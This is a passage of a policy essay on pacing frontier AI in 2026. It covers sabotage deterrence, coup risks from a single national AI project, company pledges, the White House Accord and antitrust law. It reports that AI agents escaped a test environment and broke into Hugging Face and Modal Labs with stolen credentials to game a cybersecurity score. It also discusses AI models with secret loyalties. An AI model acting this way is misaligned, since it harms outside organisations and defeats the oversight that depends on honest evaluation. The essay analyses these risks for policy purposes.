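Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position, without any agreement. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside the centres. If they are right, an openly announced national project would invite an attack.

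The threat of sabotage deters only if rivals would gain by carrying it out. Suppose a project has a probability *q* of ending in dominance or disaster, either of which would do a rival an amount of harm *L*. Sabotage works with probability *r* but brings retaliation that does the rival harm *C*. The rival gains from sabotage if *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

A rival would find *q* hard to judge. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a commercial model, and a breakthrough in algorithms would require no new construction. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count spying on rival projects and setting thresholds for escalation among the open-ended problems that technical fixes cannot solve.

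The chance of success, *r*, may also be low, because a state can rebuild data centres and keep copies of weights elsewhere. Aschenbrenner expects attacks and wants the government to defend the data centres. Good defences would lower *r* further, but a rival that saw them being built would have a reason to strike before they were finished. Some Americans made a similar argument for attacking the Soviet Union before it built its first bomb.

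Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. *C* might then be as large as *L*, and because *q* and *r* are both below 1, the attack would not be worth making. Covert sabotage has a lower *C* and is a more credible threat, but its damage is easier to repair. Mutual assured destruction has less of this problem because it only has to stop states from using weapons they already have, while MAIM has to stop them from building something.

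The threat of sabotage seems too unreliable to prevent a national project. It could still make such a project more dangerous, because another government that believed it was about to lose its independence might attack even if it was unlikely to succeed.

### Whether one project would remove domestic checks

A national project could also threaten its own country's citizens. As long as several companies have frontier models, no single person controls all of them, and a company can refuse what a government asks. Anthropic refused the Defense Department in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to War on the Rocks, it lost its contract, and the department declared it a "supply chain risk", a designation the courts found unlawful. If the government ran the only project, nobody outside it would have a frontier model to withhold.

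Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed this objection in two works. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do the work of those others. They warn about AI models that are loyal to a leader, models with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A single project would make the last of these more likely. In an earlier paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar tentatively opposed centralising. They were unsure how it would affect security and the race with China, but thought it would probably concentrate power.

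Aschenbrenner replies that private development is the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He writes that the American military is already strong enough to seize power, but that the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it from doing so. He also notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's senior officials.

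Companies have less democratic legitimacy than the government. War on the Rocks points out that voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, while AI executives answer to investors. But it also notes that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. The nuclear chain of command is therefore a doubtful model for controlling superintelligence.

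A footnote in Situational Awareness further weakens the reply. Aschenbrenner writes that an executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would already have replaced most of them. AI would also replace most of the staff of a government project, and eventually much of the army, so a coup might no longer need the officers whose refusal he relies on.

Davidson and colleagues would replace some of these lost checks by training AI models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. Such measures seem necessary under any arrangement, since competing companies check each other only while they remain close in capability. If one pulled far ahead through recursive self-improvement, its competitors would offer little protection, and the public would have to depend on the government.

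### How a national project could lead to dominance

A national project would use much the same methods as wartime-style coordination. In both, a public authority would limit competition because of an emergency, pool chips and knowledge, and pay private firms to do the work. A national project might even be easier to slow down, because one order could stop it. Foreign governments seeking a mutual limit would also have only one American developer to deal with.

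The War Production Board directed companies that stayed separate. Merck and Pfizer shared what they knew about penicillin and were still competitors after the war. If the AI companies merged their researchers, models and chips, it would be hard to separate them again. Aschenbrenner expects them to return to civilian business once "the initial peril has passed", with military uses reserved for the government. He does not say who would decide that the peril was over, and the people in charge of the project would have the most to lose by declaring it over.

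Other countries would have even less influence. On the Allied Maritime Transport Council, each government kept its own ships and could see the common records. Aschenbrenner would offer countries outside his coalition the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the United States would enforce this if necessary. Baruch's plan committed the United States to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Project has no equivalent step, so the United States would keep the lead that was meant to allow time for safety work, even after that time had passed.

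## The AI companies' attempt to agree a slower pace in 2026

In the second half of 2026 the leading American AI companies considered slowing down together while staying separate, the opposite of a national project. By 5 December they had promised safety checks and begun to admit outside evaluators, but had not agreed on any limit to how fast they developed AI.

### The Hugging Face attack and the July statement

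In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing frontier AI. Scientific American reports that the company gave few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic's conditions were that all the leading developers take part and that they have a credible way to show they had slowed down.

In July Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents were responsible. According to Axios, the agents had escaped their test environment and also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to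 pause its model training.

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 signers were anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, but most signers could not commit their employers to anything.

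### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now. In his first essay on pacing he gave two reasons: the growing role of AI in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents in the attack had acted like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

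Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying. Researchers can now observe such behaviour directly, so they could use the extra time.

Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considered them the key to checking any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. The later steps required others to agree, first companies in democratic countries and then authoritarian governments.

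Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back releases is a much weaker commitment, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman's and Musk's replies. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

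In October 2026 Anthropic gave six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the commitments but thinks neither company has given full employee-like access, because both also want to protect their intellectual property.

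### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

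1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

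The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that turning the controls into law might make sense. But the accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

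Zuckerberg called the controls and audits "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could carry out all four layers faithfully and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies own many of the data centres that other AI developers rent, so any plan to ration compute would need both companies' cooperation.

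### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its main task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It also handles the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton leads it together with three other officials:

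- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot order a company to do anything. Its first assignment is the report on AI's risks and opportunities, which is due at the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

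Roosevelt gave Donald Nelson authority over American factories within six weeks of Pearl Harbor, whereas it took almost eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure to create a body that can only coordinate and advise. The two events are hardly comparable, since the AI break-in hurt nobody. Even so, giving the body more legal power might not have led to a slower pace. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump puts staying ahead of China and the economic gains from AI above public concerns about the technology.

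### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. He also described what Anthropic was doing on its own.

Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, before developers train it for particular kinds of behaviour. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining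 to January*. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic's other measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

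The exemption invites the same mislabelling as the priority ratings of 1942, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable.

OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

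Pachocki suggested basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a lower figure means better prediction. People can also guess the next word, so in principle perplexity allows a comparison with human ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could use that method to make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

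OpenAI's limits come closer than Anthropic's waiting period to addressing what people fear, but they depend on a measurement that nobody yet knows how to make well. The waiting period avoids this problem because days are easy to count, although someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

### Why six weeks may buy only a few days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about one day gained for every two or three weeks of delay.

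The delay stops only the big run. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, so its staff can find better methods to use when that run starts. Its existing models can still write code and help with experiments. Other companies are not waiting: Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If one of those companies was going to reach a dangerous capability first, a delay at Anthropic does not change the date.

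The 14-day rule might do more, because it would apply again to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Who has adopted it | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Anthropic | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
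| 14-day wait after each new model | Anthropic | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Nobody; Amodei wants it in law | 126 days, to superintelligence |

The waits do not add up to a longer delay because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. While Anthropic is the only company waiting, the industry as a whole will also lose less time than the table shows. In September, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, so a government that wanted that much time would also have to restrict something else, such as compute.

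### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the US government itself reportedly asked for a pause, but for national security reasons. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to suspend their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

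The two companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The same objection applies to pacing in general, but it is stronger for mathematical discoveries, because a few people with a good model can repeat one, whereas training a frontier model takes many chips.

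The episode shows that two fierce rivals can take a common position on a specific danger. But keeping results secret is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its main product. Such secrecy also resembles General Groves's approach in the Manhattan Project more than the open accounts of the Allied shipping boards.

### Whether anyone can check the pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. The company set the original date, will choose the new one and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work.

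There is some outside evidence for the delay. On 26 October, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators could also check the start of a training run and the use of a new model, if Anthropic gives them the right records and lets them publish what they find.

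Checks on one company will not reassure its rivals unless all of them accept similar checks. Mowshowitz worries that a company such as xAI or Meta could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without taking the reports seriously. He adds that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually uses. Outside audits would help only if a bad result had consequences, and the accord provides none.

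### Who gains from a slower pace

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for a first sale of shares. Amodei's second essay came eleven days later, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. The blog Tech Trenches wrote that the announcement looked like marketing, but it also noted that an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. If investors had known about the delay since October, hearing about it again probably explains little of the rise.

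In June, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made a simpler version of the charge, pointing out that Anthropic would still earn billions of dollars in revenue during a general pause. That is true of any company with a successful product. It explains why a pause might appeal to the leading companies, but it does not show that a pause would be bad for the public, and Anthropic does lose possible sales by holding back new models. Tech Trenches mentions a larger sacrifice, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

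Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, told Freedom Bunker's readers, in effect, that the leading companies would use their large legal teams to write regulations that shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch.

The risk of exclusion depends on the rule. Licences and long audits would favour large companies, which can afford them. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hurt the leader most, because companies catching up would not have to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, that could make a later race more dangerous, since a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Any agency that can extend a waiting period can also use it to favour one company, so Amodei's outline would need some way for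 courts or Congress to review the agency's decisions.

### Too little, or too soon

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and he likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case one 14-day wait per generation would total 84 days.

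Lifland also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

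Amodei opposes a pause because he worries about authoritarian states, thinks AI's benefits are large, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether his opposition depends on the worry about China or on the other two reasons, which would still apply if China agreed to stop.

The United States may have more room to slow down alone than either side assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American companies. They copy proven American methods and train on the outputs of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. These estimates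 suggest that the United States could slow down alone for some months, perhaps a year. The many years that Lifland thinks necessary would still require China's agreement.

Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and sceptical bloggers recall that some of the people now worried also worried about GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019. That comparison is less convincing after 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Alberto leaves open whether such incidents show that the technology is uncontrollable or that the companies are negligent. Meta, for example, blamed a badly configured test. Better engineering could prevent such mistakes without a general slowdown, although companies are more likely to be careless when they are racing each other.

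The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, stands between the two camps in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. It wants governments to prepare now for a slowdown but not to impose one yet. The institute takes the signs of self-improvement seriously. In one experiment, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. But no one can tell from such results when AI will be able to do all of AI research, and slowing down too early would delay its benefits.

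This is close to what the employees asked for in July, and the wartime record supports preparing in advance. The Controlled Materials Plan took five months to start after it was announced, even though the Board already had legal power over the metals. A government that waited for clear danger before training inspectors or choosing a measure could lose at least as much time. Deciding when to move from preparation to a slowdown is harder. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, there is little time left to prepare, and companies would still need legal permission to agree on a common pace.

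## Whether competition and emergency law allow rival AI companies to coordinate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans any agreement "in restraint of trade". AI companies that agreed on a common pace of development would risk breaking it unless the government had ordered or approved the agreement. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay and asked for a narrow waiver. Six days later, four of the companies' customers sued.

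### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without considering any excuse, because such agreements so often do damage. These include price fixing and limits on output, in which rivals agree to develop or sell less than they otherwise would. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause takes the form of an output limit.

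Suppose three AI companies agree to stop training for three months because one of their models has learned to design viruses. They could try to show that the pause left customers with better products if the court applied the rule of reason, but a court applying the per se rule would ask only whether they had agreed to stop.

Even the rule of reason might not protect rival AI companies that coordinate. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

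Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger distinguishes the two cases better, but no company can know in advance whether a judge will accept that distinction.

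The federal government cannot remove the antitrust risk by promising not to prosecute, because state attorneys general and private customers can bring their own cases, and a customer who wins collects triple damages. Attorney General Jackson's 1941 letter left companies similarly exposed until Congress passed the wartime exemption in 1942.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett's scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and holds back related research. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same. Work resumes once the developers have studied the capability and met agreed safety thresholds.

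The scheme has four versions, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines for antitrust risk:

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's own contract with a shared auditor | In between |
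| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Among the three versions that need no new law, those that would make a pause more effective also carry more legal risk. A voluntary pause is legal because each company remains free to ignore it, but for the same reason its rivals could not rely on it. To make a pause dependable, companies would commit themselves in writing, notify each other of failed tests, admit inspectors and punish anyone who cheated. A plaintiff could use all of these measures as evidence. The written commitment would prove the agreement, the notices would show rivals exchanging sensitive information, and the inspections and penalties would show them enforcing the agreement, as a cartel does.

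Rival AI companies can avoid a contract with one another by using a shared auditor, but when one company's model fails the auditor's tests, the others still have to stop work. Felstead thinks objective tests by an independent auditor would at least let the companies argue for the rule of reason. Courts have applied that rule to sports leagues because teams cannot sell a contest without agreeing on its rules. The comparison seems weak, since AI companies have sold frontier models for years without any joint pause.

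OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist, and Felstead thinks stopping and assisting together could amount to an illegal agreement.

### What companies can already do together

Much safety cooperation carries far less legal risk because it does not limit what anyone sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, has an arrangement for sharing safety information. There is a good case that agreements of this kind are already lawful, but a much weaker one for a pause or for an agreement to keep prices high enough to pay for safety research,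 which would be price fixing whatever its purpose.

Companies now have less official guidance on which collaborations with competitors are legal. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew joint guidelines on the subject that had been in place for more than two decades. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work among AI companies.

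New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal command have not conspired. He considers such a law unlikely in the near term, and he opposes a general exemption for an industry that is already highly concentrated.

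### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

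Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

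The plaintiffs argue that the companies' request for a waiver proves they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. If courts accept that reasoning, a company that openly asks the government for permission will create evidence for anyone who wants to sue it.

The claim that there was an agreement looks weak so far. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by rivals is not enough to state a claim. Amodei's rivals welcomed pacing without committing to any speed, and Google kept releasing new models, so any loss to its subscribers is hard to identify. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is more of a problem for the companies, because that work could have included unpublished commitments.

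SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and move its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the suit (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that decision did not settle whether pacing is legal.

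A group of nonprofits also sued the companies and Meta in a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to Atkins (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. If the nonprofits won, the antitrust problem would probably disappear, since the companies would be stopping under a court order.

### How section 708 permits an agreement

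Congress has already created one way for rivals to cooperate under government supervision. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the descendant of the wartime exemption, provides for voluntary agreements. The text in the U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He or a Senate-confirmed official can then consult companies about an agreement. The official must first notify the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days ahead and get the Attorney General's approval.
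2. The official issues rules for drafting and carrying out agreements, after giving the public a chance to comment.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs and both antitrust agencies attend. The public gets a week's notice and can attend unless the subject is confidential. Both agencies receive a verbatim transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
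5. Once the agreement is running, a federal employee attends the meetings and the companies open their records to inspection. The official or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat their findings.

A company sued over the agreement can raise a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. This is weaker than the protection of 1942, when nobody could bring a case over a certified request. The company has to prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct fell within the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. If an official ends the agreement, the defence doesn't cover anything the company does afterwards.

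Companies cannot start this process themselves, because the defence covers only agreements "initiated by the President". The defence would not protect the work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already done together by September. Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the companies' safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Under section 708, however, the government would have to chair the meetings where the companies drafted an agreement.

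### The nuclear-fuel consortium

The Energy Department has used the procedure for nuclear fuel. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies, so that reactors would no longer depend on foreign enriched uranium. The department formed a consortium and later revised its agreement, dividing the work among three committees. One covers the supply of material, from mining to enrichment, the second covers making, using and recycling fuel, and the third covers workers, supply chains and finance.

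On 17 April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, certified that the committees' plans were necessary, finding after consulting the FTC that no less anticompetitive plan would work. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) repeats the legal test without explaining why such a plan would fail, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review was. The plans could take effect once the notice appeared. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* says the department will lead the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Energy Department.

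### What an AI pacing agreement would need

An AI agreement would have to pass the same tests:

| Test | Nuclear fuel | AI pacing |
|---|---|---|
| The president starts it | Trump ordered it in May 2025 | Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 |
| Threat to national defence | Dependence on foreign uranium | AI agents that break into computer systems |
| No milder alternative | Found in April 2026 | Doubtful, since companies could slow down separately |
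| Members represent the industry | Companies from mining to reactors | Probably needs reluctant companies too |
| Effect on output | More fuel | Fewer models, or later ones |

Until 2009, the last difference would have ruled out an agreement to hold back, because a voluntary agreement had to serve defence by developing preparedness programmes and expanding production beyond essential civilian needs. Congress then replaced those words with the aim of helping to "provide for the national defense". The section's title still mentions expanding supply, but nothing in the operative text now rules out such an agreement.

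The Attorney General's finding would be harder to obtain. Opponents would say that outside evaluators, shared warnings or a separate decision by each company would restrict competition less. The companies would need evidence that these measures had failed or could not work in time. They could also argue that separate decisions do not solve the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would be more likely to receive the finding if it were narrow than if it required a general slowdown. For instance, companies that agreed to wait a fixed time before using each new frontier model for capabilities research could still compete on price and on the models they already sell.

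Under an approved section 708 agreement, written commitments and inspections would help a company prove that it stayed within the agreement, whereas in an ordinary antitrust case they help the plaintiff prove that rivals conspired. The government would also have access to the records needed to check whether companies were observing a pause. Companies could withhold trade secrets and classified material from the public.

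In an emergency, the Act also gives companies a defence against breach-of-contract claims if the agreement was the main cause of the breach. That could help a developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date.

Section 708 cannot force Meta or SpaceXAI to join, and it sets no penalty for leaving. Chinese developers would also remain outside the agreement. The defence it provides applies only under American law, so a pause that affected European customers could still break European competition rules.

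Speed is another difficulty. An agency that had to write its own rules could face ten days' notice to the antitrust agencies, 30 days for public comment, 30 more before the rules took effect and seven before the first meeting. In sequence, these periods total 11 weeks, not counting bargaining or review, though some could overlap and officials can shorten the comment period in urgent cases. A faster route is available only after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", so a government that wanted to prevent such an event would have to start early.

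### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A president could therefore use section 708 to start an AI agreement even if the rest of the Act lapsed.

The Defense Production Act's powers to compel companies are temporary. Congress had extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and a House bill would add five years. In late October the administration said it would use the Act to spend $150 million to boost fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. This suggests that Congress had extended the powers again, though perhaps only briefly. The current stopgap funding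 law and several other authorities that Congress must renew expire on 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If the Act's extension is tied to that law, as it was a year earlier, the powers could lapse within days.

### The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic

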